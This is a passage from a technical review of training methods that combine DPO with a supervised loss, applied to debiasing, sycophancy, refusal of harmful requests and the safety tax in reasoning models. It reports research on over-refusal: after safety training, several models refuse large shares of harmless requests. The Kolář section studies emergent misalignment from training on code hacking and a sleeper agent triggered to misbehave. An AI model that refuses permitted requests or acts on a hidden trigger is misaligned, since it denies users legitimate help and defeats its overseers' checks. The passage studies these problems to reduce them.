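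BiasFreeBench does not test the two losses together, and DPO caused little loss of ability for a supervised term to prevent. The prompt for step-by-step reasoning reduced bias far more than either kind of training, without changing the weights, but it makes answers longer and has to be included each time.

### Overshooting into the opposite bias

On StereoSet, fully minimizing the DPO loss overshoots the ideal stereotype score of 50. The loss keeps falling as the anti-stereotypical continuation becomes more likely relative to the stereotypical one. If the anti-stereotypical continuation becomes the more likely one on every item, the score is 0, which is as far from the ideal as 100. A supervised term that imitates the chosen answer can't prevent this, because it also makes the anti-stereotypical continuation more likely.

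Combining the losses can reduce social bias without losing accuracy if the supervised term imitates both the stereotypical and the anti-stereotypical continuation. For example, suppose a model choosing between the two initially gives the anti-stereotypical one a probability of 0.3, and is trained on DPO with a beta of 0.1 plus lambda times the average supervised loss over both continuations. The combined loss is lowest at a probability of 0.92 when lambda is 0.1, and at 0.55 when lambda is 1. If the supervised term imitates only the anti-stereotypical continuation, the best probability is 1 for any lambda.

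Experiments on Llama-3-8B are consistent with this. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the model on StereoSet with each loss separately. Under DPO, the stereotype score kept falling as training continued, and the bias reversed unless the researchers controlled the run precisely. Under supervised training, the score stalled and did not easily drop below 50. The researchers attribute the stall to their data, which contained equal numbers of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical texts.

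The stall was not a general property of the supervised loss. A method in the same paper that trains only on anti-stereotypical text lowered the score from 65.2 to 47.6 on Mistral-7B, past the ideal, and from 67.7 to 55.2 on Llama-3-8B.

The group's own method, BiasUnlearn, is close to a combined loss. One part lowers the probability of stereotypical text, much as DPO does for a rejected answer. A supervised term raises the probability of anti-stereotypical text, and a KL penalty keeps the model close to the original on unrelated text. The researchers also mix some anti-stereotypical text into the stereotypical set to slow any reversal of the bias. If the score for one type of bias drops below 50, they swap the two sets for that type and continue training.

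They removed the components one at a time from a run on GPT2-large, an older model with 774 million parameters, and compared the results after 1,000 steps.

| Version | Stereotype score (ideal 50) | Language modelling score (ideal 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 53.7 | 93.0 |
| Without the supervised term | 47.6 | 57.7 |
| Without the KL penalty | 43.1 | 88.2 |
| Without the mixed-in text | 44.7 | 86.8 |

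Without the supervised term, the model could barely tell a sensible continuation from an irrelevant one. This is the clearest evidence from bias training that a supervised term can prevent damage, because the rest of the method stayed the same. The benefit would probably be smaller with DPO, which already pushes up the probability of the chosen answer, whereas BiasUnlearn's main loss only pushes probabilities down. The language modelling score also uses the same kind of short text as the training data, so it is weak evidence about skills far from that data.

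The full method kept other abilities largely intact on larger models. It lowered the stereotype score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 66.0 to 48.4. Scores on six language tasks changed by between −0.03 and +0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the MT-Bench score fell from 7.83 to 7.68 out of 10. Liu and colleagues did not run these tests without the supervised term.

### A contrary result on sycophancy

Models can also be biased towards the person they are talking to. In social sycophancy, a model approves of what users have done more readily than other people would. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to reduce this bias, and tried a supervised term with two sets of preference pairs.

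The supervised term did not help with the first set. The researchers sampled ten answers to each request for advice and chose those that took the same stance as a human answer, either endorsing the user's action or not. Plain DPO worked better than lambdas of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.6, but they don't report scores for those settings, so the size of the difference is unknown. Even plain DPO failed on general advice, where the share of clear-stance answers that endorsed the user rose from 82.6% to 89.4%, compared with about 50% for humans.

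With the second set, the supervised term made a large difference. In this method, PlurPO, the model imagines the other people affected by the user's conflict and judges which answers they would accept. The chosen answers are acceptable to everyone involved, and each rejected answer is unacceptable to at least one person. Some candidate answers come from prompting the model to respond from another person's point of view. The next table shows results at different lambdas, with the rest of the method unchanged.

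| Lambda | Answers endorsing the user (%) | Answers in the voice of someone in the user's story (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 80.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 73.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 57.3 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 43.4 | 7.8 |
| 0.7 | 49.4 | 10.0 |
| 0.8 | 33.2 | 12.9 |
| Human answers | 52.7 | |

At a lambda of 0.5, the endorsement rate came within 5 points of the human rate. At 0.8, the model was much more critical than people are. The increase between lambdas of 0.6 and 0.7 suggests some variation between runs.

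The last column shows that as lambda increased, the model more often replied as if it were a character in the user's story, for instance by describing its own hurt feelings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the loss caused this. A likely reason is that some chosen answers came from prompts to take another person's perspective, and the supervised term trains the model to copy an answer's voice as well as its judgement. An extra round of preference training reduced such replies from 3.4% to 0.6% of answers on general advice.

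The chosen answers may also explain why the two sets of pairs gave opposite results. In the first set, the chosen answers came from a model that usually sides with the user, and many of the human answers to be matched also sided with the user. Imitating them would mostly reinforce what the model already did. PlurPO deliberately generated chosen answers that pushed back, so its supervised term trained the model in a new behaviour.

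The researchers checked for capability loss with IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit. The Qwen model trained at a lambda of 0.5 scored 82.1%, compared with 82.3% before training. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so a small loss is possible. Phi-4, trained with the same method, lost 4 to 5 points on average after training on two of the four datasets, and both losses were statistically significant. The researchers report no IFEval scores at a lambda of 0, so the supervised term's effect on these losses is unknown.

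### Removing bias from models used as judges

Developers often use language models to judge other models' answers, but these judges are biased and may favour an answer because it is longer, sounds more confident or cites an authority. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained judges to ignore twelve such features, but did not use a combined loss. They used supervised training and then reinforcement learning for judges that write out their reasoning first. For judges that only output a score, they used a loss that contrasts one good answer with several bad ones, with no supervised term.

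The table shows results for a reasoning judge based on Qwen2.5-7B. The altered pairs keep the same better answer but add a misleading feature, such as an invented citation in the worse answer. The last column gives the share of originally correct judgements that became wrong after the alteration.

| Training | Accuracy on original pairs (%) | Accuracy on altered pairs (%) | Correct judgements reversed (%) |
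|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 |
| Supervised only | 72.8 | 60.8 | 26.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 71.7 | 76.5 | 12.7 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 |
| The same two stages, without bias examples | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 |

Most of the reduction in bias came from reinforcement learning, and the supervised stage added a little. Accuracy on the original pairs stayed about the same as before training. But the debiased judge scored 1 point lower on the original pairs, and between 0.7 and 3.7 points lower on four general tests of judging, than a judge trained with the same two stages but without bias examples. The score-only judges had similar losses on the original pairs, where accuracy was 1.5 points lower for Qwen and 2.6 points lower for Llama than with ordinary preference training.

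The debiased judges may also have overcorrected and learned to penalize the features they were meant to ignore. A judge that ignored the added features should be about equally accurate on original and altered pairs, but the score-only Qwen judge reached 75.5% on the original pairs and 80.5% on the altered ones. In most of the altered pairs, the misleading feature is in the worse answer, so a judge can score well by treating confidence or citations as a sign of a bad answer. Such a judge would underrate good answers that have those features. Zhou and colleagues could test for this by adding the same features to the better answer.

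## Can the combination reduce harmful behaviour without losing ability?

Preference training meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests can make it refuse fewer of them. Razin and colleagues found this with two models that already refused most such requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They gave each model unsafe prompts from the refusal test SORRY-Bench and sampled two answers to each. If only one answer was a refusal, they marked it as preferred. If both or neither were refusals, they used a reward model to choose the preferred answer. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

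For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO therefore mostly lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of a very similar one, and likelihood displacement moved the probability to answers that complied. The researchers had not tried to keep the models helpful, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop in refusals.

Adding a supervised term to the DPO loss prevented the drop in refusal rate. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers, as measured by a length-adjusted CHES score, raised the refusal rate more than the supervised term did. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when more pairs were kept. Pairs with the highest scores tended to contain two refusals or two compliant answers, and training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate.

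The pairs with two compliant answers may partly explain why the supervised term did less well. In those pairs the chosen answer is harmful, and the supervised term trains the model to imitate it. Filtering removes most such pairs.

### A preference loss as a guard

The supervised loss can also cause the harmful behaviour. In 2025, researchers reported that training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Alignment*, Kolář (2026) used the supervised loss to train Qwen3-4B to hack code and added a DPO loss meant to keep it behaving well elsewhere.

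During training, the method uses a frozen copy of the model to check whether the motive, reasoning and result of each answer were ethical. An answer that fails becomes the rejected one in a preference pair, and a newly generated ethical alternative becomes the chosen one. The supervised loss has weight 1 and the DPO loss has weight 0.1, which is a lambda of 10 in the notation used here. The supervised targets are hacking solutions, not the chosen answers.

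A larger Qwen model scored answers to 24 harmless questions for alignment. Over five runs, the average score was 91 ± 0.7 with the DPO loss and 85 ± 2.1 without it. Adding the DPO loss left accuracy on the hacking task nearly unchanged and made training about 3% longer. Steering the model with the supervised loss alone, without rejected answers, did not work. Representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal activations, scored 90 ± 0.8, so the one-point lead over it may be due to chance.

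Kolář found that the judge gave 85 or 90 to answers that it disagreed with but that showed no misbehaviour by human standards, so an average of 85 doesn't show how many answers were harmful. The comparison measured only the ability that the supervised loss was teaching, so it provides no evidence about older skills such as mathematics. The guard also can correct bad behaviour only once it appears. When Kolář applied it to a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave only after a trigger, the review found nothing to correct until the trigger appeared.

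### The safety tax in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers often make them safer by supervised training on harmful requests paired with either plain refusals or careful reasoning copied from a stronger model. These experiments use the supervised loss without DPO, so they show how much ability the supervised part of a combination can take away.

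In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on three publicly available safety datasets that include reasoning traces. They compared the results with those from a preference method and from reinforcement learning. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, AIME is a mathematics competition for strong school students, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

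| Training | AIR-Bench refusals (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 74.2 | 59.5 |
| Supervised, R2D-R1 data | 43 | 60.1 | 51.8 |
| Supervised, SafeChain data | 29 | 67.6 | 57.0 |
| Supervised, STAR-1 data | 51 | 74.7 | 59.8 |
| Contrastive pivot optimization, R2D-R1 data | 55 | 68.3 | 53.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, STAR-1 prompts | 58 | 75.2 | 58.3 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a one-point change means little, but the 14-point loss with R2D-R1 is substantial. R2D-R1 also barely improved safety, and SafeChain made the model both less safe and less able. STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 carefully filtered examples, did almost no harm. Contrastive pivot optimization, a preference method unrelated to CPO despite the same initials, produced more refusals and lost less ability than the worst supervised run did on the same data.

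Jia's group suggests that supervised training harms reasoning by making the model too certain. Using AIME problems and versions of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the group measured uncertainty about the next token after words such as "wait" and "but", where a chain of thought can change direction. The supervised STAR-1 model was less uncertain than the original model, while the model trained by reinforcement learning stayed closer to the original. But lower uncertainty did not reduce the STAR-1 model's AIME score, which was 46.3% before training and 46.9% after.

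The fit between data and model also affects how much the training improves safety. STAR-1's reasoning traces came from DeepSeek-R1. Training on them raised the average score on AttaQ, another safety test, by 0.39 for the DeepSeek model but by only 0.02 for IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny, which started from a higher score.

### Safety data in the model's own words

If the damage comes from training on text unlike the model's own, rewriting that text in the model's style should help. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on s1.1-7B in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They asked the model to rephrase each reasoning trace and answer in a safety dataset, then trained it on the result. They kept the original text where a rewrite was too long or commented on the task instead of doing it. The table gives averages over four reasoning tests and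 three safety tests.

| Dataset | Reasoning, original text (%) | Reasoning, rewritten (%) | Safe answers, original text (%) | Safe answers, rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Before safety training, the model scored 57.8% on reasoning and 38.3% on safety. DirectRefusal, which pairs harmful requests with a fixed short thought and a refusal, did the most damage. It reduced accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 81.4% to 10.2%. With rewritten data, accuracy fell only to 65.6%. The largest remaining loss in the table is with R1-ACT, which still lost 15 points with the rewritten data.

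The size of these losses depends heavily on how hard the researchers trained the models. Xie's group and Jia's group both trained on STAR-1 for five passes, but Xie's group used a learning rate ten times as high. STAR-1 lowered the MATH500 score of s1.1-7B by 27 points in Xie's experiments, and that of the DeepSeek model by 0.2 points in Jia's. The learning rate may not account for the whole gap, because the models differ and Xie's group cut answers off at 5,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 in Jia's tests. Still, as in the experiments by Lin's group, a smaller learning rate might avoid much of the loss.

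Xie's group also varied the share of rewritten text in a set of 600 DirectRefusal examples. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none of the text rewritten to 66.4% with all of it rewritten. In a separate experiment that varied the number of original examples, accuracy with 600 of them was 16.4%. The two runs with 600 original examples appear to have the same set-up, so the 12.6-point difference between them suggests that results vary considerably between runs. The gain from rewriting, 37.4 points, is about three times as large.

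A model can also write the safety data from scratch. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) added an instruction before each harmful request, telling the model that the request was harmful and that it should refuse. The model wrote its own safety reasoning and refusal. It answered harmless requests without the instruction. A separate safety classifier removed unsafe answers, and the researchers trained the model on the rest with the supervised loss.

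A short calculation shows why a model's own safe answers disturb it least. Let $a$ be the share of the original model's answers that the classifier accepts, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}$ be the original model restricted to those answers. For any source $q$ of accepted answers,

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\log a + \text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}^{+})$$

If the classifier accepts 20% of the model's answers, every source of safe answers is at least 1.61 nats away from the model. The model's own accepted answers are exactly that far away, and answers from another model are farther. The refusal instruction changes which safe answers the model writes, so Lee's method doesn't reach the minimum exactly on harmful requests. Even so, Qwen3-1.7B's average loss before training was much lower on its own safety data (about 0.44 nats per token) than on STAR-1 (1.99).

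The next table shows results for two sizes of Qwen3. Harmful answers are given as a percentage on HarmBench, reasoning is the average score on four tests, and false refusals are the percentage of harmless XSTest requests that the model refused.

| Safety data | 0.6B: harmful answers | Reasoning | False refusals | 4B: harmful answers | Reasoning | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 45.0 | 5.2 | 38.2 | 74.5 | 0.8 |
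| DirectRefusal | 43.9 | 40.6 | 83.6 | 33.1 | 74.3 | 32.0 |
| SafeChain | 58.6 | 39.9 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 73.9 | 2.0 |
| STAR-1 | 56.6 | 41.7 | 22.4 | 33.7 | 74.6 | 6.8 |
| Self-generated | 40.4 | 44.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 77.2 | 2.8 |

Training on self-generated data made both models safer with little or no loss of reasoning ability. Data from a different model did not preserve reasoning as well, even when that model was of similar size. When Lee's group trained Qwen3-1.7B on safety data that a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had written by the same method, average reasoning accuracy fell by 22.6 points.

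The instruction to refuse is essential. When Lee's group left it out, training made Qwen3-8B no safer. They sampled five answers to each request and kept the request only if all five were safe. A request that the model handles safely half the time passes that filter only 3% of the time, so the data were mostly requests the model already handled well. The method also assumes that the model can recognise harm when told to look for it, which may not be true of a model without earlier safety training.

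Lee's group then replaced the supervised loss on harmless requests with a KL penalty towards the original model, measured on that model's answers. On Qwen3-0.6B, this raised the reasoning score from 44.0% to 45.5%. The average of the three harmful-answer rates and the false refusal rate fell from 29.7% to 26.4%. Reinforcement learning scored 45.7% on reasoning but had a worse average, 37.0%, and took about six times as long, including the time to generate the data.

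### Low-rank updates

Another remedy, LoRA, limits how the weights can change. It adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix it updates. At rank 1, the update to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three DeepSeek reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on DirectRefusal. LoRA made them about as safe as full training did and kept their reasoning close to its original level, with slight drops in some cases, such as the 14-billion-parameter model on code. Rank 1 was enough, and updating only the middle third of the layers worked nearly as well as updating all of them.

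Their explanation is that refusing needs a change in very few directions, while reasoning is spread over many. In a simplified linear model, they prove that the loss on the old task is at most about

$$C \cdot \frac{r - r_{\text{needed}}}{D}$$

where $C$ is the loss from forgetting the old task completely, $r$ is the rank of the update, $r_{\text{needed}}$ is the rank that the new task requires, and $D$ measures how many directions the old task is spread over. With a rank of 4, a required rank of 1 and a $D$ of 100, the bound is 3% of $C$. If $D$ is small, even a slight excess of rank does damage. LoRA did not give a good trade-off on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model without reasoning training, and the researchers suggest that following simple instructions is spread over fewer directions.

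The proof assumes that the two tasks use perpendicular directions, so it does not cover cases where safety and ability directly conflict. Yuan's company-filings model also used LoRA and lost 30 points on routing, so low rank alone does not guarantee that a model keeps its abilities.

The results from Lee's group fit the favourable case. All their models used LoRA, and training on DirectRefusal lowered Qwen3-4B's reasoning average by only 0.2 points, whereas full training on the same data lowered that of Xie's model by 39 points. But low-rank training can still make a model refuse far too often, even when it preserves the ability to solve problems. The Qwen model refused 32% of harmless requests.

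Xie's group combined rewritten data with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the base model at lower precision. The model scored 98.7% on safety and 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its reasoning score of 57.8% before training. The matching run on the original data scored exactly the same as the untrained model on all three tests in the safety average. Either that run changed almost nothing or the table contains a copying error, so the comparison can't show how much the rewriting added.

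### When a trade-off is unavoidable

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, treats the conflict as a matter of angles. Suppose that safety improves when the model's hidden vectors move in a direction $v$, and an ability improves when they move in a direction $c$, both of length 1. Training can move the vectors by a total distance of at most $B$. If $\alpha$ is the angle between the two directions, the tax rate is

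$$\tau = (v \cdot c)^2 = \cos^2\alpha$$

and the largest gain in safety that leaves the ability unchanged is $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$. At a tax rate of 0.01, a developer can have 99.5% of the possible safety gain without touching the ability. At 0.36 the figure is 80%, and at 1 it is zero. With several abilities, $\tau$ is the squared length of the part of $v$ that lies in the space spanned by all their directions.

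Young describes a tax rate of 1 as the case where any gain in safety requires a loss of ability. This is true only if the safety and ability directions are opposite. If they are the same, safety and ability improve together, but the tax rate is still 1 because the cosine is squared. For a single ability, a trade-off is unavoidable only when $v$ points exactly away from $c$. For several, it is unavoidable only when $v$ is a sum of movements that each lower one of the abilities. In every other case, some small change improves safety without lowering any ability, although the gain may be small.

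Some of the overlap may arise only because a model represents far more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated directions can't all be perpendicular. If $m$ abilities have no real connection with safety and the hidden vectors have $d$ dimensions, chance overlap adds about $m/d$ to the tax rate, or 0.024 for 100 abilities and 4,096 dimensions. Chance overlap shrinks in wider models, but overlap that comes from the tasks themselves remains.

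Young derives these results without an experiment, and Xie's two model sizes allow only a rough check. After full training on DirectRefusal, the MATH500 score fell by 71 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 18 points for the 32-billion-parameter one, the pattern chance overlap would produce. On GPQA, the larger model lost more, 25 points against 14. But the smaller model had dropped to 25.8%, about the score expected from random guessing, so it had little room to fall further.

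### Projecting away the conflict

The same geometry suggests a remedy during training. If a safety step would lower an ability, training can remove the part of the step that does so. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the safety loss and $g_c$ the gradient of a loss that measures the ability. When their inner product is negative, the two losses conflict, and the corrected safety gradient is

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_c)}{\lVert g_c \rVert^2}\, g_c$$

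Consider a model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, both starting at 0. The safety gradient is always $(-0.6,\ 0.8)$, and the capability loss is $x + 2y^2$, whose gradient at the start is $(1,\ 0)$. The inner product of the two gradients is −0.6, so the tax rate is 0.36. An ordinary step of size 0.1 moves the weights to $(0.06,\ -0.08)$. The corrected gradient is $(0,\ 0.8)$, so a corrected step moves them to $(0,\ -0.08)$. To first order (using only the slope at the starting point), the corrected step leaves the capability loss unchanged, but the actual loss rises a little because it is curved.

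| Update | Fall in safety loss after 1 step | After 10 steps | Rise in capability loss after 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.100 | 1.00 | 0.073 | 1.88 |
| Corrected, with $g_c$ measured only at the start | 0.064 | 0.64 | 0.013 | 1.28 |
| Corrected, with $g_c$ measured at every step | 0.064 | 0.14 | 0.013 | 0.025 |

The rise in capability loss after one corrected step is proportional to the square of the step size, so halving the step size cuts the rise to a quarter. Over a long run, an old measurement of $g_c$ gives little protection because the direction that harms the ability has changed. Measuring $g_c$ at every step protects the ability well, but safety progress slows as the weights approach a point where the two gradients are exactly opposite. Beyond that point, improving safety further means losing some ability.

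*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* applies projection to supervised training, DPO, and supervised training followed by DPO. Its method, OGPSA, periodically measures gradients on small sets of general data and removes any part of the safety gradient that lies in the space those gradients span, including parts that would have improved general ability. In the two-stage training, projection raised the average gain over all tests from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Those averages mix safety with general ability, so they don't show how much ability the projection saved.

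*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes only the conflicting part, using the formula above. Training begins with supervised learning on 100 safety examples and continues with reinforcement learning on a mixture of safety, reasoning and harmless requests. The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with parts of the method left out. The measure of safe reasoning covers both whether the chain of thought correctly identifies the risk and whether the answer is safe.

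| Version | Safe answers, StrongReject (%) | Safe reasoning | MATH500 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.2 | 31.7 | 92.8 | 39.8 |
| Full method | 99.6 | 78.0 | 93.1 | 33.7 |
| Without projection | 98.9 | 68.7 | 90.6 | 32.5 |
| Without reasoning data | 98.3 | 61.9 | 90.6 | 30.1 |

The paper says the method effectively eliminates the safety tax, but the full method lost 6 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Projection raised scores by 2.5 points on MATH500 and 1.2 on LiveCodeBench, though either difference could be sampling noise. Mixing in reasoning data gave the same benefit on mathematics and a larger one on code. At 671 billion parameters, the method raised safe reasoning from 47.1 to 78.4 and lowered MMLU from 86.6% to 85.3%.

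Sun's group proves that the total loss of reasoning ability is bounded by a sum of squared step sizes, as in the two-weight example. The proof covers plain gradient steps, but optimisers such as AdamW rescale each weight's update separately, which can bring back part of what the projection removed. Projection also protects only the abilities that the reference data measure.

### Refusing harmless requests

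A model that refuses every request that looks dangerous may get a perfect score on a test of harmful requests and still solve mathematics problems, so over-refusal has to be measured separately. Sun's group measured it on three sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, again with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

| Training | Harmless requests refused (%) | Safe answers to harmful requests (%) |
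|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 2.0 | 59.3 |
| STAR-1 | 35.0 | 94.3 |
| SAVeR² without harmless requests | 47.7 | 99.0 |
| SAVeR² with harmless requests | 22.3 | 96.1 |

Training on harmless requests more than halved the false refusals but lowered safety by 3 points. The model still refused almost five times as many harmless requests as it did before training.

Models learn to refuse from very few examples, so it is easy to train them to refuse too often. Xie's group raised the share of safe answers from 38.3% to 98.2% with only ten STAR-1 examples, but the model then refused about 70% of the harmless requests in XSTest. Training on ten harmful examples from R1-ACT led to refusals on 56% of the same XSTest requests. The rate was 19% with the full R1-ACT set of 959 examples, which also trains the model to recognise when a request is not harmful. A supervised term whose targets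 are all refusals carries the same risk, so the supervised data should include helpful answers to harmless requests that look dangerous.
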